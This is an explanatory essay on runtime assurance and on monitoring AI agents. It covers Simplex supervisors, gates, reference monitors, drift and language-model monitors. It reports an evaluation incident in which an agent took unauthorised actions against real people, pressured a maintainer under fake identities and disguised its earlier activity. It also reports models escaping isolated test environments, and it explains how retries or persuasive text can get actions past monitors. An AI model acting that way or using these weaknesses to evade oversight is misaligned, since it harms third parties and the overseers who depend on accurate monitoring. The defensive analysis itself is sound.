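A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The driver is the advanced controller and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops, then keeps it stationary. The decision module chooses between the two controllers every 0.5 seconds.

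A car at speed *v* with braking *b* needs *v*²/2*b* to stop, which is 40 metres here. The car is therefore recoverable as long as the obstacle is more than 40 metres away. But the module can't wait until then, because the driver may accelerate for half a second before the module can act again. In the worst case, the car covers

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

in that time and reaches 21 m/s. To stop from that speed, it needs another

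21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres.

The module must therefore brake now if the obstacle is nearer than 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

If the obstacle is 60 metres away, the module can leave the driver in control. Even if the driver accelerates as hard as possible, the obstacle is still 49.75 metres away half a second later, when the module brakes, and the car stops 5.65 metres short of it. If the obstacle had been 54 metres away and the module had waited, the car would have hit it at just under 2 m/s.

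The margin depends on how often the module checks, how much it can observe, and its physical model. With one decision per second, the threshold would rise to 69.4 metres. If the module could also read the driver's command for the next half-second, and that command was to coast, 50 metres would be enough. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², an induction based on 5 m/s² would still be valid, but it would not apply to the car. A module still using the 5 m/s² model would leave the driver in control at 60 metres, and the car could hit the obstacle at more than 6 m/s.

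The module can override a far more capable driver, such as a racing champion or a neural network that took months to train, because it only has to work out whether the car can still stop. That calculation takes two measurements and a few constants. The module can't steer, follow a road or read a sign, and it has no information about where the car is going.

Air forces already rely on a supervisor of this kind. In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and performed the only manoeuvre its F-16 version has, rolling the wings level and pulling up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

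However, Auto GCAS deliberately doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, and its protection ends if the pilot turns it off. Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told them that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. They therefore designed it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which the manoeuvre could still work, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

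### Two ways to relax the design

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays disabled after an override until someone turns it back on. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues let it improve and return automatically. Their advanced controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. While the baseline controller is in charge, the network keeps proposing commands, but they go only to a simulation. Further training penalises the proposals that would have made the system unrecoverable. The decision module returns control to the network once the system is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation shows that another override isn't imminent.

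Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the module overrode the network 456 times, which led to about 71,000 training updates. They then ran the original and retrained networks without a supervisor from the same 1,000 starting points. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

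The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The baseline controller can only turn the pump off, since nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The module therefore has to simulate the patient's blood glucose and block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. A deliberately undertrained network gave unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, but gave none after 61 updates.

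In a side experiment with a balancing pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and they used only the safe one for training. When tested without the filter, these networks gave unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 runs, while networks trained with penalties gave none. A learning component's clean record under supervision may therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave alone.

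Neural Simplex leaves the baseline controller and the decision module unchanged, and both still need verification in advance. It relaxes the requirement to examine the advanced controller before returning control to it. Eight bad runs in a thousand are acceptable for a network that the decision module will always supervise.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the baseline controller. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.) It is hard to build a baseline controller that provably works from every state the advanced controller may reach, especially for machines with complicated dynamics. In Black-Box Simplex, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller extends it into a complete plan that should end in a permanently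 safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

The induction is now on the stored plan. Engineers supply a safe plan at the start, and the module replaces the stored plan only with another safe one, so the stored plan is always safe. Both controllers can therefore be wrong at every step without causing an accident.

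Sheikhi and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s flying across a circle towards each other. Their baseline controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

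A supervisor can keep a system safe but prevent it from doing its task. When 13 simulated robots had to cross a circle, the supervising module at first switched all of them to the backup plan whenever any robot's plan was unsafe. The robots never collided, but they kept turning back, and none reached its target. Once the module could switch robots individually, about 94% reached their targets.

| | Original Simplex | Neural Simplex | Black-Box Simplex |
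|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Unverified | Unverified, retrained during operation | Unverified |
| Baseline controller | Verified in advance | Verified in advance | Unverified; the module checks each plan |
| Decision module | Verified in advance | Verified in advance | Verified in advance, with more to compute during operation |
| After an override | Someone re-enables the advanced controller | Control returns automatically, usually after retraining | Control returns when a new plan passes |

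Black-Box Simplex moves verification from the design stage into operation. The module needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to simulate each plan in time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) takes a similar approach to safety certificates, which are functions meant to show that a controller is safe. Its method verifies learned certificates during operation, a short distance ahead, instead of once in advance.

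### When can engineers replace the supervised component?

Engineers should be able to replace the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof if the proof doesn't depend on it. This would be especially useful for AI models, which developers update far more often than anyone could recertify a whole system. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is possible. In their terms, a generator proposes actions and a gate admits or rejects them. The generator can be anything from a trained controller to a language model that writes plans.

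They begin with a common way of building a gate that doesn't work. Suppose the gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits a bad one 5% of the time. If the generator makes one proposal, the risk is 5%. But many generators try again after a rejection. If every proposal is bad and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)*ᵏ*

after *k* attempts, or 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. The generator needs no bad intent for this, only variety and persistence. If the gate's errors always coincide, retrying adds no risk. Without knowing how the errors are related, engineers can only assume that the risk may grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

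The remedy is to control a different error, which is the probability that the set of actions the gate would admit in the current situation contains a bad one. The gate should work out this whole set before considering any proposal. Wan and colleagues call the gate setwise sound if this probability is low. They prove that this is exactly the right requirement, because the probability equals the highest probability with which any generator could get a bad action through. The braking module meets this requirement. At 60 metres, it has established that every acceleration up to 2 m/s² is acceptable for the next half-second, so the driver can change their mind as often as they like.

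Over a whole run, the probability of a safety violation is at most

Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*,

whatever the generator does. Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the system's state is ever wrong, *ε*ₜ is the chance that its calculation goes wrong at step *t*, and *η* is the risk left in the design itself, including the fallback. If the gate follows a fixed rule, as the braking module does, every *ε*ₜ is zero. If it also observes the state perfectly, Γ is zero too, and what remains is the guarantee of the original Simplex design.

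The bound holds even if a hostile generator replaces the original mid-run. A worse generator makes the gate reject more and the fallback act more often, which reduces performance but not safety. The gate may use the generator's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted actions, but it must not use them to widen the set, for example by skipping the check when the generator reports high confidence, because a hostile generator would always report high confidence. The bound also assumes that the generator cannot bypass the gate, which engineers have to establish separately.

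### When the gate can't observe everything

All of this depends on what the gate can observe. Suppose the car's sensor gives the same reading in fog for an obstacle at 50 metres as for one at 60. Leaving the driver in control is acceptable at 60 metres but not at 50, and no rule based on that reading can permit it in one case and forbid it in the other.

Wan and colleagues put a number on this. Take two states that call for different decisions about the same action. Let *α* be the chance that the gate admits something bad in the dangerous state, and *β* the chance that it rejects the action in the harmless state. Let *δ* measure how well the gate can tell the states apart, from 0 if its observations are equally likely in both to 1 if they never overlap. Then

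*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

In the fog *δ* is 0, so a gate that keeps *α* down to 1% must reject at least 99% of harmless cases. With a better sensor that raised *δ* to 0.6, it would still have to reject at least 39%.

Safe operation is still possible despite the inequality. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous state in advance, for instance by keeping obstacles off the road. The gate can also permit only actions that are acceptable in both states, or hand over to the fallback when there are none. In the fog, it would brake at both 50 and 60 metres. Poor observation then slows the car, and would make it unsafe only if the gate permitted an action that is acceptable in just one of the states.

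### A robot and a software-writing agent

The argument for a simple supervisor depends on four conditions. Engineers must be able to state the safety property precisely, and the supervisor must be able to observe the state the property depends on. The fallback must work from every state the supervisor permits, and the switch to it must happen in time. Sha adds that faults in the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the verified ones, which is a separate problem.

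Phan and colleagues' rover meets all four in simulation. It has to stay at least 20 centimetres from obstacles. Its 32 distance sensors have a range of 2 metres, and it can stop from top speed within 20 centimetres. The module checks every tenth of a second. The obstacles don't move. Phan and colleagues also assume that the controllers have access to the full state and that an obstacle can protrude only a limited distance between two sensors.

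A robot in a busy street would meet the conditions less fully, since people move and a neural network may have to estimate distances from camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose AI models. Some of its switching thresholds would be set by testing, and the paper states that such thresholds are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees. The switching logic could still be proved correct, but the proof would depend on unproven estimates.

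An AI agent that writes software is a harder case. Some safety rules are easy to state, such as that the agent may change files only in the project folder and contact only listed addresses. A gate made of ordinary code can enforce these rules, and operators can then switch to a more capable agent without redoing the argument that the rules hold. But an edit inside the project folder can introduce a serious security flaw without breaking either rule. Nobody has a formal definition of harmless code for a gate to check, so a monitor would have to judge the agent's work without one, which is very different from comparing two distances.

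Much of the relevant state is also hidden. Deleting a folder is harmless if there is a backup and may be disastrous if there isn't, but the command is the same in both cases. A gate that reads only the command, like the car in the fog, can't tell which case it is in. It can check for a backup first, but it can't check whether another company's service relies on a setting the agent is about to change, or where people will use the code next year.

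The obvious fallback is to stop the agent. This is usually harmless while the agent is editing files, because people can restore the earlier versions. But stopping it halfway through moving a customer database may leave the data unusable, and no fallback can recall an email. An insulin dose can't be undone either, but the artificial pancreas can predict its effect with a model of the patient. Nobody has a comparable model for everything an agent might do. Operators can partly make up for this by running a command on a copy of the system first, much as Black-Box Simplex simulates a plan, but this reveals only the effects that the copy reproduces.

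Timing is the only condition that the agent often meets more easily than the robot. A car keeps moving while the module calculates, but most files don't change while a command waits, so a gate can hold the command for a minute or until a person has read it. However, a flaw that passes review may do nothing until the code runs months later, when the gate can no longer prevent the harm.

The software-writing agent thus lacks both a complete safety property and an observable state, and it has a reliable fallback for only some of its actions. Developers fill these gaps with a trained monitor that judges each proposed action, which is close to the design that Wan and colleagues warn about. If the monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the agent tries again after each refusal, the chance that a harmful action gets through during the task may be much higher than 5%. The operators also can't rely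 on the 5% figure after replacing the agent, because they measured it on the previous agent's actions.

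## Does separation keep the supervised system from influencing its supervisor?

Simplex and the gate that Wan and colleagues describe are safe only if the supervised component can't bypass or corrupt its supervisor. Building a system in two parts doesn't guarantee this, because separation of concerns, as in Rainbow's external controller, is a way of organising code. The system also needs isolation, a security property that holds if one part can't read, change or stop another except in ways the operators allow.

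A managing system can be separate from the system it manages without being protected from it. Suppose the health service and its managing system are two programs that run on one server, under the same user account. They satisfy Weyns's internal principle. But because they share an account, an attacker who takes over the service program can also open the file with the adaptation goals and raise the permitted failure rate from 10% to 100%. The loop would still work as its engineers verified it, but it would accept any provider, however often that provider failed.

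### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for isolation since Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and did little against what Anderson calls a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take control of the operating system. Anderson argues that designers had never planned for such a person. They presumed that any apparent violation was an accident, so their controls contained only accidents and errors. ENTRUST leaves a similar gap by assuming that the managed system works properly apart from faults.

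Anderson's remedy is the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. It applies fixed permissions and, unlike a monitor in AI oversight, doesn't judge whether a permitted action is harmful. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must check every attempt, or in Anderson's terms, it must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, engineers have to treat those programs as part of the security mechanism too.
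- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the check could give itself any permission.
- It must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, or that it meets the first requirement.

Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed the requirements for a checking mechanism. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and it wasn't tamper-proof, since several teams had already broken into it.

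Anderson didn't think such break-ins could replace analysis. They can reveal flaws, but a team's failure to break in doesn't show whether the system is secure, because the result depends so much on the team's skill. This problem was still theoretical in 1972, because no team was known to have failed.

### Two supervisors against three requirements

A typical managing system is not always invoked, because it isn't on the path between the managed system and the outside world. When a patient's device sends data to the medical service, the call goes straight to the provider, and a probe reports it to the loop afterwards. That is sensible when the loop's goal is an average over 100 calls, but it means the loop can't stop a particular call. The decision module in Simplex can stop a particular command because every command passes through it.

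The textbook definition of a managing system doesn't require it to be tamper-proof. Whether it is depends on how its engineers deploy it. Its strongest point is that the logic of a loop like Rainbow's or ENTRUST's is short enough to analyse. But the software that the loop runs on is much larger, and includes the operating system and, for ENTRUST, the virtual machine.

A language-model monitor has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If the software that runs an agent's commands waits for the monitor's verdict before each one, and the agent has no other way to act, the monitor is always invoked. A monitor that reads the transcript after the task has ended doesn't meet this requirement, however good its judgement. Operators can also run it on a separate machine, where the agent can't change the monitor's weights or instructions. But the monitor fails the third requirement, because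 no available method can analyse how a large language model will respond to every possible input.

Developers can partly get around this by dividing the work. A small conventional program could hold the agent's credentials, enforce fixed permissions, and run or refuse each command, while the language model only advises it. Engineers could realistically make this program meet all three requirements. The model's judgement would be as uncertain as before, but a mistaken approval could not give the agent more access than those fixed permissions allow.

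### What research on self-protecting software found

Researchers in self-adaptive software study protection against attacks under the name self-protection. In 2014, Yuan, Esfahani and Malek surveyed 107 papers on self-protecting systems. They classified each approach partly by how far it separated the protecting layer from the software it protects, and they warned that the protecting layer itself becomes a target. *Design and Analysis of Self-protection* (Skandylas, 2021) cites the survey's finding that 83% of the approaches had at least some separation between the layers. It also cites the findings that 95% monitored for threats and 86% responded to them, but only 18% planned ahead to prevent them.

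The 83% measures how researchers arranged their designs, and it is little evidence of whether the managing layer would survive an attack. Few researchers seem to have checked, and Skandylas knew of no research, "formally or otherwise", on the security of the managing system or of the adaptation process, although several groups had analysed managed systems. Adaptation also gives attackers new opportunities, because changing a system's configuration changes which weaknesses it exposes and may reveal information.

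Skandylas's own approach puts security analysis inside the loop. Before adapting, the loop models how an attacker could exploit each available option, ranks the options with a probabilistic model checker, and selects the most secure. This makes the managed system harder to attack, but it relies on the loop itself being intact.

More recent work starts from the possibility that an attacker already controls part of the system. *SAFER-D* (Stadler, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2025) deals with networks in which small devices report to intermediate nodes, which report to a central server. Loops on the higher nodes usually adapt the lower ones, and Stadler and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this hierarchy. Attackers who take over one device can move to its neighbours and then up to the managing systems. If they disable an intermediate node, the devices below it stop receiving adaptations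 just when they need them.

SAFER-D therefore puts two MAPE-K loops on every node. One adapts the node, while the other exchanges security levels with other nodes and tracks which of them respond. When a node stops responding, the others exclude it and carry on in smaller groups. In an example with eight nodes, losing one leaves a group of four, a group of two, and one node that has to adapt alone. The nodes keep checking on the missing one and readmit it when it recovers.

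This protects the network against the loss of a supervisor, but less clearly against a corrupted one. A node is excluded when it stops responding, but an attacker may prefer to keep it running, and its reports would then still reach the loops on other nodes. Stadler and colleagues tested the security of an earlier version, but their 2025 experiments measure how easily engineers can apply the framework and how efficiently it runs.

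A managed system under an attacker's control is the closest thing in this literature to an untrusted AI model, because both may act against their operators. Operators can often restore hacked software from a clean copy, but if a model acquired an unwanted tendency in training, every copy of it has that tendency.

### The influence that isolation leaves

Anderson suggests writing permissions as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Here is an invented matrix for a coding agent and its monitor, in which the recorder is a small trusted program that logs every command the agent issues.

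| | Project folder | Action log | Monitor's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | no access | no access |
| Recorder | no access | add entries | no access |
| Monitor | read | read | read |
| Operators | read, write | read | read, write |

If a reference monitor enforces this matrix, the agent can't rewrite the log or the monitor's instructions. But the agent can still influence the monitor through what it reads: the project folder, which the agent writes to, and the log, which consists of commands the agent chose. Operators can't close these paths, because the monitor has to see some of the agent's work to judge it.

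A conventional managing system also depends on data that the supervised system produces or affects. For example, a false sensor reading can mislead ENTRUST's loop. A language-model monitor reads text, which can sway its judgement as well as misinform it.

A matrix also shows only direct access, but influence can travel in several steps. For example, the agent might write to a folder, another program might summarize the folder's contents, and the monitor might read the summary. Engineers must search the whole network of permissions to find such paths, and the results may change whenever somebody opens a new connection.

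Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar problem in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. Their main example is a simulated AI agent that plans medical evacuations for an army and may share casualty records only with certain facilities. They show that no single formula in the first-order temporal logic they use for timing rules can express this restriction for networks of every size. Engineers could list every path in a small, fixed network in advance, but the list would be out of date as soon as the agent opened a new channel. Their spatial check therefore searches the network as it is when the agent proposes an action. Before any record moves, the check can block the agent from opening a channel that would put one within reach of the wrong facility.

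### Evidence that the agent doesn't write

Operators can choose evidence that the agent has less control over, even though they can't make a monitor independent of the agent's work. Suppose the coding agent reports that it has repaired a failing test. The monitor could rely on that report, which the agent wrote, or check the action log, which shows whether the agent ran the test and what the test printed. Or a separate program could run the test again on a fresh copy of the project. The result of that rerun is the most independent evidence, but only if the agent couldn't edit the test, so the operators should keep their own copy of the test outside the project folder.

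In Kekatos and colleagues' design, a trusted component between the agent and its tools records every call and result in a standard format. The monitors read these records, not the agent's own account of what it did. So a fault in the agent's planning can't falsify the record of its calls.

The records still contain text that the agent wrote, such as the description of an aircraft's cargo. The design therefore tracks the basis for each verdict. Separate checks cover locations, the order of events, and the content of the text. Each returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The worst verdict returned by any check becomes the overall verdict. A check that finds suspicious words in a description can return only a presumption, and operators decide in advance whether a presumed violation stops the agent or goes to a person.

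Kekatos and colleagues tested the design on evacuation and military supply, with nine harmful and nine harmless sequences of actions for each. Without monitoring, all the harmful sequences succeeded. With all three checks and the stricter policy on presumptions, none succeeded, and the system refused no harmless action. The text check only looked for a fixed list of cue words, so these results don't show how well it would handle unfamiliar wording.

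They also looked for holes in their own design and found two. The engineers had missed three of the agent's tools that could place records somewhere without triggering the spatial rule, so the rule was not always invoked. A forged authorisation also satisfied an obligation that was supposed to bind the agent, because the system accepted evidence without establishing who had issued it. The rules themselves were correct in both cases.

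Operators can also reduce the harm from the monitor's errors by limiting what the agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions it needs for its task. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and tested emergency shutdown procedures. It advises against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A firewall applies the same rule whatever the agent writes, so it can block connections to outside computers even if the agent ignores an instruction not to make them.

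### How the AI Security Institute changed its test environment

AISI learned the value of such limits from an incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

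The barrier between the agents and AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break through it. The problem arose through the internet connection, which also linked agents that were supposed to work independently. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI discovered the activity through evidence that didn't depend on the agents' account of it. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. An independent channel was valuable because the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged its code in public. But the alarm came three days after the unauthorised actions began, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked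 them sooner.

The agent's reasoning alone would have been a poor guide. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted the justifications would conclude that no real person was at risk, whereas a log of network connections would at least show that the agent was contacting a real website.

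AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to three changes. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made the changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations.

The first change is tighter control of internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and decided to build them into the cyber tests too. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. The second change is real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. This brings the monitor closer to meeting Anderson's first requirement, although its verdicts may still be wrong.

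The third concerns the design of the evaluations. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limits in advance what the model could do. It also checks that each task has a permitted solution, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude there was none. In a later post on the incident, AISI (2026) gives the general rule that a test environment must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

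Network limits are the most dependable of these changes because they don't require anyone to interpret what the agent is doing. But they mainly restrict what an agent can reach, and it may still learn a lot from what remains within reach. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, researchers blocked an agent's access to outside networks, except through internal connections to language models, and asked it to explore its surroundings. It identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates. An agent that can learn this much may also find out that it is being tested and how its operators are watching it.

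The barriers can also have flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also from October 2026, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack these barriers, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training. But virtual machines and network software are usually far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, so even a search by the strongest models available can't show that no flaws remain.

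## What evidence remains when the supervisor is a trained model?

A language-model monitor has no explicit rules to search, so engineers can't model-check it before launch as they can ENTRUST's loop. But engineers of self-adaptive systems depended on trained supervisors before AI developers did. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) cites a review which found that the number of articles on machine learning in these systems had doubled every two years since 2014. These engineers found early on that a trained model can become unreliable without anyone changing it, a problem that AI monitors share.

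### Three kinds of drift

A managing system may use a trained model to predict how each configuration would perform, or to pick out the few that are worth checking in detail. The model learns from past data, and its outputs may become unreliable when the data change. Researchers call such a change drift. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024), distinguishes three kinds:

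- **Covariate drift:** the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a shop's customers get older, so a model that classifies them meets many people of an age it rarely met in training.
- **Target drift:** the right answer changes for the same input. A burst of network traffic may be a sign of an attack on a working day and quite ordinary at the weekend.
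- **Novel class appearance:** a kind of answer becomes correct that no training example had, such as a new type of attack.

The monitor of a coding agent can encounter all three. The agent may start working in a programming language that was rare in the monitor's training data, the operators may forbid a command they used to allow, or a new agent may cause harm in a way nobody has seen before.

Retraining can repair the damage if the right answers for the new data become available. Gheibi and Weyns's first paper describes an easy case and a harder one. In a wireless sensor network, noise from nearby construction machinery can make a model less accurate at predicting how well each network setting would work. An added layer of software detected the change and retrained the model on newly collected data without human help. In the other case, gas sensors drifted slowly at a station that mixes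 gases and sends each type to the right customers, and a person had to label some of the new readings by running chemical tests.

A monitor is more like the gas station, because somebody has to investigate an action to produce a correct label for it.

### What new options did to a sensor network

The follow-up paper deals with novel classes. Its test system, DeltaIoT, simulates a network on a university campus in Leuven, where 16 small battery-powered sensors called motes relay their data to a central gateway. Every ten minutes, the managing system can change how the network transmits. Four motes have two outgoing links each and can split their messages between those links in six ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 options.

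Users want the network to lose few packets and use little energy. These aims conflict, because a stronger signal loses fewer packets but uses more energy. Users rank regions of a graph of packet loss against energy use, rather than setting limits. The trained part of the managing system is a classifier that assigns each option to a region. The loop takes the options in random order, estimates the packet loss and energy use of each with statistical model checking, and passes both estimates to the classifier. It stops when it finds an option in the highest-ranked region that contains any.

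For the first 249 cycles of the main experiment, the network lost about 10% of its packets. Then conditions changed, and most options moved to parts of the graph that had been empty when engineers trained the classifier. Gheibi and Weyns compared several versions of the managing system over the remaining cycles. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 that depends mostly on packet loss.

| After the drift | Packet loss | Utility |
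|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 38.0% | 0.58 |
| With the lifelong-learning layer, no operator | 38.0% | 0.58 |
| With the lifelong-learning layer and an operator | 18.0% | 0.80 |
| Ideal classifier | 17.7% | 0.81 |

Gheibi and Weyns built the ideal classifier afterwards as a benchmark. They verified every option in every cycle, which took three days of computing, so the classifier is not a practical alternative.

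Model checking did not prevent this failure. It still estimated each option's packet loss from current conditions, and options that lost about 18% were available, but the classifier had no region for them. The loop tested for unfamiliar options, but it also had to choose an option, so after more than ten unfamiliar ones it ignored the test and accepted whichever region fitted best. A designer could have made the loop call an operator at that point instead.

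Every ten cycles, the lifelong-learning layer checks whether at least 20% of the recent estimates lie outside the known regions. If they do, it fits new regions to them and shows the result to an operator, who can redraw the borders and then ranks the old and new regions together. Without an operator, the layer still found the new regions, but finding them didn't help because the loop had no information on whether they were better or worse than the old ones.

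Across all the scenarios Gheibi and Weyns tried, mean utility was 0.79 with an operator and 0.68 without. They varied the users' preferences and the order in which new regions appeared, and half of these orders were easy for every version. A program simulated the operator and supplied the correct ranking straight away. The experiments therefore show how much a prompt, correct answer helps, but not how often a real operator would give one.

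Software could also warn a monitor's operators when an agent's recent commands look different from those used to test the monitor. Someone would still have to decide whether the new commands are harmful, which is harder than ranking regions in DeltaIoT, where two numbers describe each option and the whole situation fits on one graph.

### Language models that decide and language models that write

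Large language models can also work inside a managing system, but their output sometimes contains made-up facts. Li and colleagues point out that this matters less if people verify the output before the system runs, or if another algorithm evaluates it. It matters most when the model directly produces final decisions while the system is running.

In *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a language model makes those decisions. It reads a web application's measurements, searches a record of earlier decisions, simulates possible actions and chooses one, such as adding a server. A simple checker then compares the action with fixed limits, for instance a maximum of three servers. When responses become too slow, fixed rules take over. A second language model periodically revises the first one's instructions and thresholds.

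In a standard simulation, the version with GPT-5 scored 5,445 points of utility, against 5,378 for the best conventional method. The advantage is small and depends on the model, since the versions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below that method. The GPT-5 version also answered 6.2% of requests late, compared with 3.3% for the conventional method. The fixed rules prevented many late responses. In a variant with Gemini 2.0 Flash, removing them raised the share of late responses from 5.7% to 12%.

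The checker guarantees that the application never runs a fourth server, whatever the language model proposes, but it does not cover response times. The only evidence about those is an average over simulated traffic. Pandey and colleagues mention that a model checker could replace the simple checker, and they list how to assure language-based reasoning among the open questions.

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) have the language model write a short list of rules rather than control anything directly. PRISM checks the rules against a model of the new environment before the system may use them. In one test environment, a robot on a grid must visit three places in order and avoid a moving obstacle. The robot slips sideways in 30% of its moves. It must have at least an 80% chance of reaching each place and at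 least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on each leg.

Before each run, the managing system checks whether its current rule list meets these requirements on the new map, then tries the others in its library. In one worked example, the best stored list has only a 79.3% probability of visiting the second place before the third. The managing system rejects it and has the language model write another, which reaches 82.2%. If no list passes, the managing system postpones the run by default.

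On average, the first list that the language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote passed on no more than half of the maps it was written for. After the model revised its lists using PRISM's results and a search program improved them with small edits, they passed on about 90% of new maps, most of which were larger than any in training. No list passed in long games of Pac-Man, but the limit there was only just achievable at one game length and perhaps not achievable at the other.

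A bad rule list in this design wastes time or postpones a run, but it doesn't break a requirement. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and producing a new one took 808 seconds. The guarantee assumes an exact model of the environment, so it would not cover a robot that slipped in 40% of its moves on a real floor.

A monitor that judges an agent's actions is closer to the language model in POLARIS. The monitor's verdict is the final decision, and engineers cannot check it with a model checker without a formal definition of harm. At most, a language model could write a gate's permission rules, and engineers could then verify those rules.

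### Error rates in place of proof

Operators can measure how often a monitor is wrong. They need two figures, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and can usually lower one only by raising the other. Suppose a monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and flags every action that scores above a threshold. If operators lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, the monitor will miss fewer harmful actions but flag more harmless ones.

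Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both figures for a monitor in wide use. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which used to ask its users to approve each risky command. In auto mode, a second Claude model reviews the commands instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The review doesn't cover reading files or editing them inside the project folder.

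The monitor works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. In the second, it reasons through whatever the first stage flagged. The instructions thus do the job of a threshold. Anthropic tested the monitor on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

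| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real cases) | Misses (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

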